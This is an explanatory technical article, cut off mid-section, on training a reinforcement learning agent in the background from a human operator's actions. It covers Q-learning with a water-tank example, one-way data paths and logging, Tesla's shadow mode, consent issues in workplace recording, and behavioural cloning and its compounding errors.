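# Training a reinforcement learning agent in the background while a human operates the system

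## What the arrangement is and where it came from

A reinforcement learning agent is a computer program that uses a numerical score to learn which actions to take in which situations. It normally learns by trying actions and adjusting according to the scores it receives. When the agent trains in the background, a person operates the real system as before. The agent receives the same readings as the person and learns from what the person does and what happens next, but it sends nothing back to the system.

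For example, an operator at a waterworks keeps a tank at its normal level by watching a gauge and adjusting the inlet valve, letting in more water when the level drops and less when it rises. A program on a nearby computer receives every gauge reading and a record of every valve movement, and after each movement it revises its estimate of how good that movement was. The program can't control the valve, so the tank is unaffected even if the program's early estimates are badly wrong. The person at the valve is the *operator*, the program is the *background agent*, and the arrangement is *shadow training*. The same arrangement would also work for a car, a robot arm or a hospital ward.

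### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the condition of the system at a given moment, including everything that affects what happens next. The *observation* is the sensors' reading of that condition. The two match when a simple tank has a good gauge, but they often differ. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that sees only part of a room. An *action* is one of the things a controller can do at that moment, and the *reward* is a number that scores the immediate result. Engineers usually write the rule that computes the reward beforehand, so the operator does not have to score results during the shift.

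The agent tries to maximise a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If that policy is the best possible one, the Q-values are optimal, and an agent can control the system well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

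Q-learning is a standard way to estimate those optimal numbers. The agent starts with arbitrary values in a table, one entry for each pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after each step. Smart and Kaelbling, in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, use this form of the update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

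Here r is the reward that followed the action, s′ is the state that the system reached, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The bracket contains a new estimate of the action's value, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state. The update moves the old entry a fraction α of the way towards that estimate. In large problems a neural network replaces the table, but the estimate keeps the same form. Many agents also store past steps in a *replay buffer* and sample from it repeatedly, so that the same experience can be used in many updates.

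The most important term for a background agent is the maximum over a′, which uses the best next action according to the agent's own table, whatever the operator does next. This makes Q-learning an *off-policy* method, meaning that it learns about one policy from data that another policy produced. An *on-policy* method learns the value of the policy that generated the data, so if it were trained on an operator's shift, it would learn the value of the operator's habits. Smart and Kaelbling stress that with an off-policy method the source of the training samples has no effect, "in the limit", on the policy that the agent learns. But reaching that limit requires data in which every action is tried repeatedly in every state, and no competent operator would produce such data.

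### The tank in numbers

A small version of the waterworks makes these terms exact. The tank has three states, *low*, *normal* and *high*, and the operator has three actions. Water drains from the tank at a steady rate. *Open* lets in more water than drains away, so the level rises by one state. *Hold* matches the outflow, so the level stays the same. *Close* shuts the inlet, so the level falls by one state, or stays low if already low. Nothing is random. The reward is 1 for reaching or staying at normal and 0 for reaching or staying at low or high. Opening the valve when the level is high makes the tank overflow, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9.

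| Level now | Close | Hold | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low, 0 | low, 0 | normal, 1 |
| Normal | low, 0 | normal, 1 | high, 0 |
| High | normal, 1 | high, 0 | overflow, −10, run ends |

Suppose the level is normal and the operator holds for ever. The rewards are 1, then 1 again at nine-tenths of the weight, then 1 at 0.81, and so on:

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10$$

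No policy can do better, because no step earns more than 1. The other optimal Q-values follow from this one. Opening at low and closing at high each earn 1 and lead to normal, so each is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A wrong move that spills nothing earns 0, and the best policy can recover from the next step on, so the move is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Opening at high is worth −10, since nothing comes after it.

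### One turn of the loop

In shadow training the following happens at each step.

1. The system emits an observation: the gauge reads low.
2. The operator and the background agent both receive it.
3. The operator chooses an action, *open*. The agent may work out a *proposed action* of its own, perhaps *hold*, which goes into a log or nowhere at all.
4. The valve opens. The operator's choice is the *executed action*, the only one that reaches the system.
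5. The gauge now reads normal, and the reward rule returns 1.
6. The agent stores the step as a record of four items (low, open, 1, normal) and updates its Q-values.

Suppose every entry in the agent's table starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first update moves the entry for opening at low to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.5. The operator then holds at normal, and the entry for that action also becomes 0.5. When the operator holds again, the new estimate includes the value the agent has just learned, and the entry becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.975. Another hold raises it to about 1.43. If the operator keeps holding, the entry approaches 10, so the agent learns the long-run value of holding at normal without operating the valve itself.

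In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent performs the third and fourth steps itself. Bista writes that such an agent "does not passively receive a fixed dataset", since its actions influence what it sees next. A background agent has no such influence, so a mistake in its table does not lead the tank into the situation that would expose it.

### Arrangements that resemble it

*Shadow testing* looks the same to the operator as shadow training, but the program being tested is finished and does not change. It receives live data and logs its proposed actions, which people compare with what the operator did. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software in Britain's National Health Service that first ran in "shadow mode": radiologists and clinicians could not see its outputs, and reviewers went through them afterwards.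 The purpose was to gather evidence about an existing program, whereas shadow training is meant to produce one. An agent that is still learning can also log its proposals, but it changes as the log grows, so the resulting score does not measure any single version of it.

In other schemes, the agent and an existing controller take turns. Gassert and Althoff (2024) call their method "reinforcement learning in shadow mode" in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, but at each time step their algorithm executes either the agent's action or that of a baseline, which may be a conventional controller or a human. The agent therefore acts on the real system while it is still learning.

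A third family reverses the roles, so that the agent acts and a person intervenes. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a method for industrial assembly, a skilled operator first demonstrates the task by guiding the robot with a six-axis hand controller. The agent's policy then drives the robot, but the operator can replace the agent's movements with their own at any time by holding down a button. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a similar procedure, with 20 demonstrations for each task, and flags every stored step as 1 if the human acted or 0 if the agent did.

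| Arrangement | Whose actions reach the system | Does the agent learn meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow training | The operator's | Yes |
| Shadow testing | The operator's | No |
| Taking turns | The baseline's at some steps, the agent's at others | Yes |
| Agent acts, human intervenes | The agent's, until the human takes over | Yes |

The second column matters most for safety. Once an untrained policy can move the machine, protection has to come from the rule that decides whether the person or the agent is in control, from how quickly the person can intervene, or, in *SHaRe-RL*, from an additional control layer that limits contact force. The benefit of letting the policy act is that the agent gains experience of its own mistakes.

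None of these arrangements has a standard name. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as names for the same thing. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, kept 75, and found widely varying terminology and no formal guidelines. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the same review also found huge differences in how teams run such trials and what they measure.

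Robotics and machine learning researchers use the word "shadow" even more broadly. The "shadow engine" of *UniBYD* (2025), a system for teaching robot hands, blends the agent's action with an expert-guided one and executes the mixture. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) is closer to shadow training. In its "shadow phase", a controller learns from the recorded decisions of a simple warm-up policy before taking over. But no person is at the controls, and the decisions are about where to use extra trial runs while another policy trains. A reader who sees the phrase "shadow mode" must therefore check whose actions reach the system and whether the program changes while it runs.

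### History

The idea of learning from a person at the controls predates the name. Around 1990, Pomerleau described a new way to train ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. An earlier version had learned from 1,200 simulated road scenes, which took about six hours to generate and 45 minutes to learn from. Pomerleau judged that multi-lane and off-road driving would need prohibitively complex scene generators, so he had the network learn from a person driving instead. The network received the latest camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 points, and learned to output the person's current steering direction.

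Pomerleau saw two problems with training the network on a person's driving. A person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to return to it, and a long straight stretch towards the end of training would make the network forget how to handle bends. The software addressed the first problem by shifting and rotating each image to make 14 more, as if the van were slightly out of position, and correcting the steering direction to match. It addressed the second by keeping 200 examples in memory and using each batch of 15 new ones to replace old ones with similar steering directions, so that examples of the rarer bends stayed in memory. This memory closely resembles the replay buffer. Training took about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving at about 4 miles per hour, and the network could then steer the van at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

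One of Pomerleau's failures occurred on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along one side. The network learned quickly and drove well with the ditch on its right, but in the opposite direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other. It had formed only weak detectors for the road and relied on the ditch, which was now on the left. The driver had made no error, and the fault appeared only when the network steered.

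ALVINN copied the driver, a method now called *behavioural cloning*. It had no reward, so it was not reinforcement learning. Smart and Kaelbling added a reward in 2002, in the closest early match to shadow training. In the first phase of their scheme, either a simple control program or a person with a joystick drives a robot while the learning system is "passively watching" the states, actions and rewards. Once the value estimates are good enough, the second phase begins and the learned policy takes control. The first phase is meant to show the learner the parts of the world where rewards occur, and Smart and Kaelbling state that they are not trying to reproduce the driver's path. They credit Lin with an earlier, similar use of example runs, but Lin built the examples by hand, which took detailed knowledge of the robot's sensors and motion.

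The phrase "shadow mode" became widely known through cars. Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, reported that Tesla's new vehicles would run self-driving software without letting it control the car, to record when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Electrek (2017) quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, calling a similar practice "non-actuating mode". A Tesla letter to California's motor vehicle department, which Automotive Testing Technology International published in 2018, describes running features in the background and comparing them with how people drive. All three accounts describe shadow testing. Tesla used data from its fleet to develop its software, but none of the accounts describes a program that learned in the car as the owner drove.

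### Why people want it

An agent that knows nothing has to start by acting more or less arbitrarily. In a simulator this uses only computing time, but on real equipment it can be dangerous. Bista's examples are a drone, which cannot crash thousands of times, and a network controller, which cannot deliberately overload a working network. Random action can also be very slow. When rewards are rare, the agent may hardly ever receive one. In Smart and Kaelbling's simulation of a robot in a ten-metre corridor, random steering took more than two hours, at best, to reach the far end for the first time. An operator who knows the job gets there on the first run. The operator does not need to understand sensors or machine learning, so ordinary work can provide training data.

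Shadow training also avoids the need to build a simulator. Gassert and Althoff note that for many robots, industrial processes and power systems, no simulation exists or the existing one differs too much from the real system. They add that training on the physical system ties up expensive equipment for a long time and may damage it. In shadow training, the equipment continues its normal work, and the data comes from the system the agent may one day control. However, data collection is no faster. A plant yields one hour of experience per hour, and if it overflows once in ten years, ten years may pass before the agent's data includes an overflow.

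Gassert and Althoff further object that an agent learning only from an expert's data cannot explore, and that it depends on how good the expert is and how much of the system's range the expert happens to visit. They therefore let their agent act during training and accept some of the risk that shadow training avoids.

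## Recording the operator and the system without affecting either

Shadow training is harmless only if the agent's activity does not affect the equipment or its operator. Leaving out the wire between the agent and the valve does not guarantee this, because a computer that can read from an industrial controller can often write to it too, and even reading uses some network capacity. Engineers therefore aim for a data path that prevents the agent's computer from moving the valve even if its software fails or an intruder takes control of it.

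### The data path

At the waterworks, the gauge and the valve both connect to a controller, a small industrial computer that carries out the operator's commands. Many plants already send their readings and valve positions to a logging server, known as a historian, which can pass a copy to the agent's computer. The agent's computer then needs no connection to the controller. This is safer than requesting a reading from the controller every second, though direct requests would be the quickest way to supply the agent. Each request takes some of the controller's time, and several common industrial protocols use the same connection for reading a value and for setting one.

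*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) also supports this separation. It covers AI used near computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and was written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant's network pushes data out and the AI system has no lasting connection into it. Where data has to cross into a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging buffer that staff can audit. Their main worry is an intruder who uses the AI system to get into the plant, but the same design also keeps the agent's mistakes from reaching the plant.

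A firewall can enforce one-way transfer in software, though an administrator may change the rule by accident. A *data diode* enforces it in hardware, typically with a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other end, so no signal can travel back. The receiving computer therefore cannot report a lost message or request it again. To make gaps visible, the sender numbers every record, and it may send each one twice. A firewall is probably enough for a small water tank. A diode is easier to justify for a dam or for equipment that delivers chemicals, which are among CISA's examples of systems that can harm people.

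The agent also needs its own computer. Learning from a replay buffer can use all the available processor time, which might make a control program on the same machine respond late. The agent's computer should hold no password or key that the controller accepts. An engineer can check this before the first shift by logging in to the agent's computer and trying to move the valve. Every attempt should fail. CISA advises operators to run such trials on equipment built for testing before connecting anything to a working plant.

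### What each record holds

The four-item record used earlier for the tank (low, open, 1, normal) is enough for the Q-learning update. It is not enough for an engineer who later needs to find out whether the data was right. A fuller record of one step might look like this:

| Item | Value for one step of the tank |
|---|---|
| Record number | 41,207 |
| Observation as the agent received it | high, measured at 09:00:02.0 |
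| Operator's display | needle in the upper band, no alarm, refreshed at 09:00:02.2 |
| Executed action | close, at 09:00:02.9 |
| Proposed action | hold, computed at 09:00:02.3, hidden from the operator |
| Next observation | normal, measured at 09:00:04.0 |
| Reward | 1, under version 2 of the reward rule |
| Agent version | 312 |
| In control | operator C |
| Run ended | no |

The recorded observation has to be the one the agent received, because software between the gauge and the agent may round readings or fill in missing ones. If engineers keep only the raw signal and reprocess it with newer software, they may get a different state from the one the agent used. The operator's display needs its own entry in the log because it may lag behind the gauge or show an alarm the agent never receives.

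The log should take the executed action from a sensor on the valve, because a record of button presses would be wrong whenever the valve stuck. It would also miss an automatic cut-out that closed the valve, which is one reason to record who or what was in control. The log should also include the agent version, because a proposal to hold may have come from a table that the agent corrected a minute later. CISA recommends logging the time, inputs and outputs of an AI system under an identity distinct from any user's or machine's. The separate identity also prevents anyone from mistaking a proposed action for an executed one.

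Engineers often revise the reward rule, and they can recalculate old rewards only if the records include the measurements that the new rule uses. For example, if they later decide that large valve movements cause too much wear, they would need a record of how far the valve moved, because the stored rewards alone would not show it.

The last entry keeps the agent from treating the end of a recording as the end of the run. Suppose recording stops for the night while the operator is holding at normal. If the agent treats that step as the end of the run, it counts no later reward and estimates the value of holding as 1. If the record shows that only the recording stopped, the agent can add the discounted value of the next state, and the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

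### A two-second clock error

The gauge and the valve may have separate clocks. Suppose the tank is a small test rig that moves one step every two seconds, and the valve's clock is two seconds fast. The operator has been holding at normal, opens the valve by mistake, closes it when the level reaches high, and then holds again. A program that matches the two logs by their timestamps pairs each level with the previous action:

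| Gauge time | Level | Operator's real action | Action paired with it in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | normal | open | hold |
| 09:00:02 | high | close | open |
| 09:00:04 | normal | hold | close |
| 09:00:06 | normal | hold | hold |

The next level and the reward both come from the gauge, so they keep their correct times. The step at 09:00:02 therefore enters the replay buffer as (high, open, 1, normal), as if opening the valve had brought a high tank back to normal, when it would have made the tank overflow. Once the agent has learned that the normal level has a value of about 10, its estimate for opening the valve at the high level moves towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but the correct value is −10.

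Collecting more data with the same clocks would not help. Closing the valve never leaves the tank high, so a log that records every action one step late never pairs *close* with high, and the entry for that pair, the one correct action, stays at 0. An agent trained on this log that chose the action with the highest value would open the valve and flood the room.

A clock error matters more the faster the system changes. Two seconds would hardly matter in a reservoir that takes hours to fill, but a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 56 metres in that time. The operator will not notice the fault, since the real tank behaves as usual, but it appears in the records. The step at 09:00:04 is recorded as (normal, close, 1, normal), which is impossible because a draining tank cannot keep its level with the inlet shut. Engineers can search the log for impossible steps like this one. They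 can also ask the operator to make one sharp valve movement and check that the inlet flow changes at the same recorded time.

The best prevention is to timestamp both signals with a single clock before they leave the plant. Computers on an ordinary network can correct their clocks by exchanging messages with a time server, but a computer behind a data diode cannot send messages to the server. It should therefore keep the plant's timestamps and add its own only to show when each record arrived.

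### How a silent agent can still affect the system

Even with a one-way link, the agent can influence the system through shared equipment or through people. The basic test is to switch the agent on for randomly chosen shifts and compare the results with those from shifts when it is off. Testing recording without learning helps locate the cause of any difference. If the valve responds late only when the agent is learning, the computation is the likely cause, but if recording alone slows the valve, the problem is in how the data is copied.

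Such a comparison is poor at detecting rare harm. If no overflow occurs in 200 shifts with the agent on, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 200, or 1.5% of shifts, at the 95% confidence level. Engineers learn more from quantities they can measure at every step, such as the delay between a command and the valve's movement, or the time the level spends outside its normal range.

**Shared computing and network load.** In a fictional planning example, CISA caps data collection at 80% of network bandwidth. It also advises plants to test AI systems for added delay. The test should run while the agent is learning at full speed, and it should measure the slowest responses. Suppose a valve normally responds in 50 milliseconds but takes three seconds once an hour. With a command every two seconds, that one slow response raises the hourly average by less than 2 milliseconds, so a comparison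 of averages would probably miss it.

The operator may see the agent's proposed actions on a shared screen or in an open log file, or hear about them from a colleague. If the operator then follows them, the agent influences the data it learns from. Frequent agreement between the two does not prove that this is happening, since both respond to the same gauge. A better test is to replace the agent's proposals with random ones for a while. If the program picks among the three valve actions with equal probability, an operator who cannot see the proposals will match them one time in three on average, whatever the operator's habits are. Over 900 steps, a match rate above about 36% would suggest that the operator is learning of the proposals. The test should run only when the level is normal, so that following a bad proposal does not cause a spill.

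CISA warns that false alarms from AI systems add to operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further mistakes. It also suggests ideally putting displays for monitoring an AI system within the operators' existing screens. That suits a program that advises operators, but with a background agent it would break the separation between the agent and the operator, so warnings about the agent should go to other staff. An engineer can test the separation by unplugging the agent's computer, filling its disk and feeding it an absurd reading, one at a time, and checking that nothing changes on the operator's console.

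People may work differently when they know they are being recorded. An operator might avoid a shortcut that works well but breaks the written procedure, and the shortcut would then be missing from the agent's training data. Turning the agent off for a shift does not reveal this effect if the operator still believes the recorder is running. A better test is to compare current valve movements with those stored in the plant's historian (its database of process data) before the project was announced. A company with several plants can also start recording at each one on a different date, so that a change in weather or demand is not mistaken for an effect of the recorder.

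A log of proposed and executed actions makes it easy to score operators by how often they agree with the agent. If managers act on these scores, operators have a reason to copy an agent that may be wrong, and the agent then learns from copies of its own choices. When Meta began recording its employees' computer use as AI training data, it promised not to use the data in performance reviews, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Such a promise is easier to check if the system logs everyone who opens the scores. Auditors can then see whether operators' choices change after a manager views the scores, and whether the scores are used in decisions about bonuses, shifts or discipline.

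### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla described its best-known practice, shadow mode, in letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which oversees tests of self-driving cars in the state. In its letter for the year to 1 December 2017, quoted in Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla reported no "disengagements", or failures of autonomous driving, because it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads. It wrote instead that features in its customers' cars run in shadow mode "without actuating vehicle controls", and that it compares them with drivers and with Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system.

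In another letter, which Electrek published, Tesla added that the features control nothing "whatsoever" and that virtually all customers consent. This definition addresses direct control of the steering and brakes, but not indirect ways of affecting them, such as putting extra load on the car's computer.

The letter in Electrek refers to anonymised driving data that Tesla collects over the air, including data from "targeted roadways" and from situations that it later uses to train self-driving features. Tesla therefore selects at least some of the data it collects. These passages contain no rule for choosing a clip, no clip length and no figure for the share of driving that cars upload. The letters don't support the claim that a car sends a clip each time its software's choice differs from the driver's.

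*How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) reports that Tesla's cars sent their data to the company, which trained its algorithms on it, tested them and put them into a later software update. At a 2015 event, Elon Musk described the process in grander terms, saying of the fleet, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." He also called each driver using Autopilot an "expert trainer". But much of the data came from cars that were steering or changing lanes automatically. The executed action in such data is sometimes the software's own, and a learner that took it for the driver's choice would be copying an earlier version of itself.

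Selecting clips also biases the data. If a company mostly uploads difficult junctions, these will be far more common in the data than on the road. This helps an agent practise difficult cases, but it makes the data unreliable for estimating how often anything happens.

All of this is Tesla's own account, and the company also used the 2018 letter to explain why it had no test results. California has not accepted shadow mode as a replacement for testing. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* reports that Tesla has logged no autonomous test miles with the state since 2019, and quotes a law professor who has advised the department as saying that the regulators are ready and Tesla is not.

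### Consent, workplace monitoring and bystanders

Recording everything the agent needs also produces a detailed record of a person at work. In 2026 several companies began collecting such records on a large scale, mostly to train robots to use their hands or software to operate computers. None of these projects is known to be shadow training in the strict sense, in which an agent learns from rewards during the shift, but they raise the same questions about the people being recorded.

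Meta's programme is the best documented. In April 2026 the company announced that it was installing tracking software on its US employees' work computers (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots. A spokesman told Platformer that models meant to help people with everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people do them (*The week that Meta employees became training data*). Platformer wrote that the company had presented the tool to staff as "a silent observer".

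Employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 of them signed a petition to end the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They feared the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. In June Meta allowed them to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request permanent exclusion, according to Hale's *'We have heard your concerns'* (2026). These concessions protect privacy but leave gaps in the data. If people pause the recorder whenever they handle something sensitive, an agent will learn least about the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

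Meta halted the programme on 22 June 2026. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that private conversations, performance data and transcriptions had been open to everyone in the company. The promise about performance reviews had restricted how managers were supposed to use the data, but for a time any manager could have read it. Business Standard reported in September that the programme was still on hold and that Meta would make participation optional if it resumed. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

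Some factory workers in India learned even less about the purpose of the recording. At a garment factory near Delhi, personnel staff told tailors that head cameras would let clients see the quality of their work. Yadav (2026), in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements*, describes how a young tailor and his friends opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and voices. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a woman who packs aprons for $90 a month had worn a camera three times before a reporter told her the footage was for training robots. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. Other workers sign up knowingly and are paid by the hour.

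On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers who train AI (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). The complaints describe up to 19 trackers and the recording of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Scale AI rejects the allegations, arguing that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

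Scale AI's defence depends on how much a person's agreement counts when refusing could mean losing their income. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is valid only if it is freely given, which is hard to show when an employer asks for it. In *Why Employment Surveillance Clauses Are Void, Not Just Risky, Under DPDP Regime*, Saruparia and Kachhawaha (2026) go further and argue that contract clauses allowing employers to log keystrokes have no legal force under India's data protection act, though a court may not accept this argument.

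New legislation has so far dealt mostly with problems other than the recording of operators' work. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarises four laws on AI at work that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. One forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, so it would apply to a manager who fired operators on the agent's scores alone. The others cover notice of layoffs, systems that infer emotions or collect nervous-system data, and surveillance in bathrooms. In Xinhua's summary, none of the laws restricts recording ordinary work to train an agent. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center welcomed them but told Merchant, in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), that employers' use of electronic monitoring still had "literally no rules of the road".

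European workers have stronger rights, including the right to ask a company for the data it holds on them. Uber drivers have used this right in labour disputes. But the European Commission has proposed changes that would weaken all EU workers' data rights, according to a trade union institute's study covered in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

Bystanders have even less say than workers. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava and Sigamany, 2026) reports that a staffing company pays the vendors to wear head-mounted cameras while they work. The vendors have agreed to this, but their customers may not know they are being recorded. Tesla's reference to consenting customers likewise leaves out the pedestrians and other drivers whom a car's cameras record. The simplest protection is to collect less. The tank's agent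 needs only a gauge reading and a valve position, so a control room has no reason to add a camera or microphone for it. ALVINN did use a camera, but it steered a van from images far too coarse to identify a face.

At the waterworks, the operators should know before the first shift what the system records and that the agent may one day do part of their job. They should be able to refuse without penalty, and the records can use a code in place of a name. Letting someone withdraw later is harder. CISA points out that measurements used for training may remain in statistical form inside the model, so deleting an operator's records does not remove what the agent learned from them. The surest remedy is to retrain the agent on the remaining records, so the engineers need to know which records came from which operator.

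## Choosing what the agent learns: the operator's actions or a reward

A clean log records what the operator did and what happened next, but engineers must choose what the agent should learn from it. The agent can copy the operator's actions (behavioural cloning), infer the goal behind those actions and pursue it (*inverse reinforcement learning*), or maximise a reward that engineers have stated in advance, as the tank's agent has done so far.

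The choice matters most when the operator is imperfect. Suppose one operator at the waterworks distrusts the gauge, so whenever it reads high, she holds for two readings and closes the valve on the third. Each wait earns no reward, so her habit is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 from the first high reading. A good clone reproduces the two waits. A Q-learning agent learns that closing at high is worth 10 and holding is worth 9, so it would close at once. An agent that infers goals might conclude that she wants a normal level but also likes to leave the valve alone. Whether her habit is a fault or a sensible precaution depends on whether the gauge really gives false readings, and that may not be clear from the log.

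| What the agent learns | What it needs from the log | What else it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's actions | Observations and executed actions | Nothing | The operators are skilled and conditions will stay the same |
| The operator's goal | The same, in unbroken sequences | A simulator or a model of the system | The task is easy to show but hard to score, or the equipment will change |
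| A stated reward | Observations, executed actions, next observations and rewards | A sound reward rule and varied data | The result is easy to measure and the operators make mistakes |

### Copying the operator

Cloning treats each observation as a question and the operator's action as the right answer. For a valve that can open by any amount, the program usually minimises the average squared difference between its own output and the operator's action. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) gives essentially this formula:

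$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Here sᵢ is a recorded observation, aᵢ is the operator's action, N is the number of records and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy π. The formula contains no reward, so a badly written reward rule cannot harm the clone, but nothing in the formula distinguishes the operator's good actions from her bad ones.

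Squared error works poorly when people do the same job in different ways. If drivers steer left around a fallen branch half the time and right the other half, the action with the smallest average error is to drive straight into it. A richer model, such as a diffusion model, can represent both choices and pick one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* compares cloning with a diffusion model to ordinary cloning. On a task learned from human recordings, in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, the diffusion clone scored 61.1 and the ordinary clone 25.8. Of the six offline reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison, one scored 68.9 and the others scored below 9, with a low of −1.0.

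A clone can also fail because people's actions depend on what they did a moment ago. At the high level, the cautious operator's log contains two holds for every close. A clone that uses only the current reading and picks the most frequent action will hold forever, and the level will never come down. *Action chunking* fixes this by having the clone predict several actions at once and carry them all out before it takes another reading. Every sequence of three actions that the operator starts at the high level includes one close, so a clone that predicts three actions at a time always brings the level down.

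Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, reproduced this failure with simulated robots. They wrote scripts that move a robot arm roughly as people do, along narrow, smooth paths where each movement depends on earlier ones. On two tasks, clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh examples, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better. In other tests, the clones' performance kept improving after their loss on unseen examples began to rise. This complicates shadow training, where the easiest thing to measure is how well the clone predicts the operator.

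### How small errors compound

The classic objection to cloning is that one mistake can lead to many more. Suppose a job lasts T steps and the clone departs from the operator's choice with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations the operator meets. If each mistake affected only its own step, the clone would make εT mistakes on average. But a mistake can take the system somewhere the operator never went, where the clone has no example to follow. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong.

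The chance of at least one such slip during the job is no more than εT, and a slip costs no more than T. The expected cost is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this limit is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. A closer count gives about 5, since an error halfway through the job can spoil only the remaining 50 steps. By either count, doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples the limit. The limit comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state problem in which this growth actually occurs, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) recounts.

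In the tank example, the worst case can be expected when the log contains no recoveries from a high level. If the operator holds the level at normal all day, the clone gets no examples of a high tank. If the clone then opens the valve once by mistake, the tank reaches a level that isn't in the training data, and opening the valve again makes it overflow. With a few recoveries from high in the log, the clone would learn to close the valve at that level and would correct the first mistake in one step.

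Foster and colleagues also show that quadratic growth can be avoided. They study clones trained with *log loss*, which means trained to give the operator's recorded actions the highest possible probability. If the operator always does the same thing in the same state, and the clone's model can represent that rule, the chance of a slip anywhere in a run has a limit that depends on the number of recorded runs but not on the length of the run. A slip can still ruin everything after it, so the clone's shortfall in performance relative to the operator grows in proportion to T. Quadratic growth can still occur if the operator's actions vary in the same state. Human operators do vary, and they may react to things the clone cannot see, so engineers should not count on avoiding quadratic growth.

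Compounding errors may not explain every failure either. Park and Levine point to a recent experiment in which a clone chose a new action at every step but based it on an older observation. It did as well as a clone that used chunks, even though it had as many chances to go wrong as an ordinary clone. This suggests that part of the problem comes from how people's actions depend on their earlier ones.

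### Why DAgger is not available to a silent agent

The standard cure for compounding is to ask the expert about the situations that the learner gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the best-known version, called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. The program trains a clone on the expert's data.
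2. The clone controls the system, at least part of the time, and a recorder stores the states it reaches.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those states.
4. The program adds the answers to the old data and trains a new clone.

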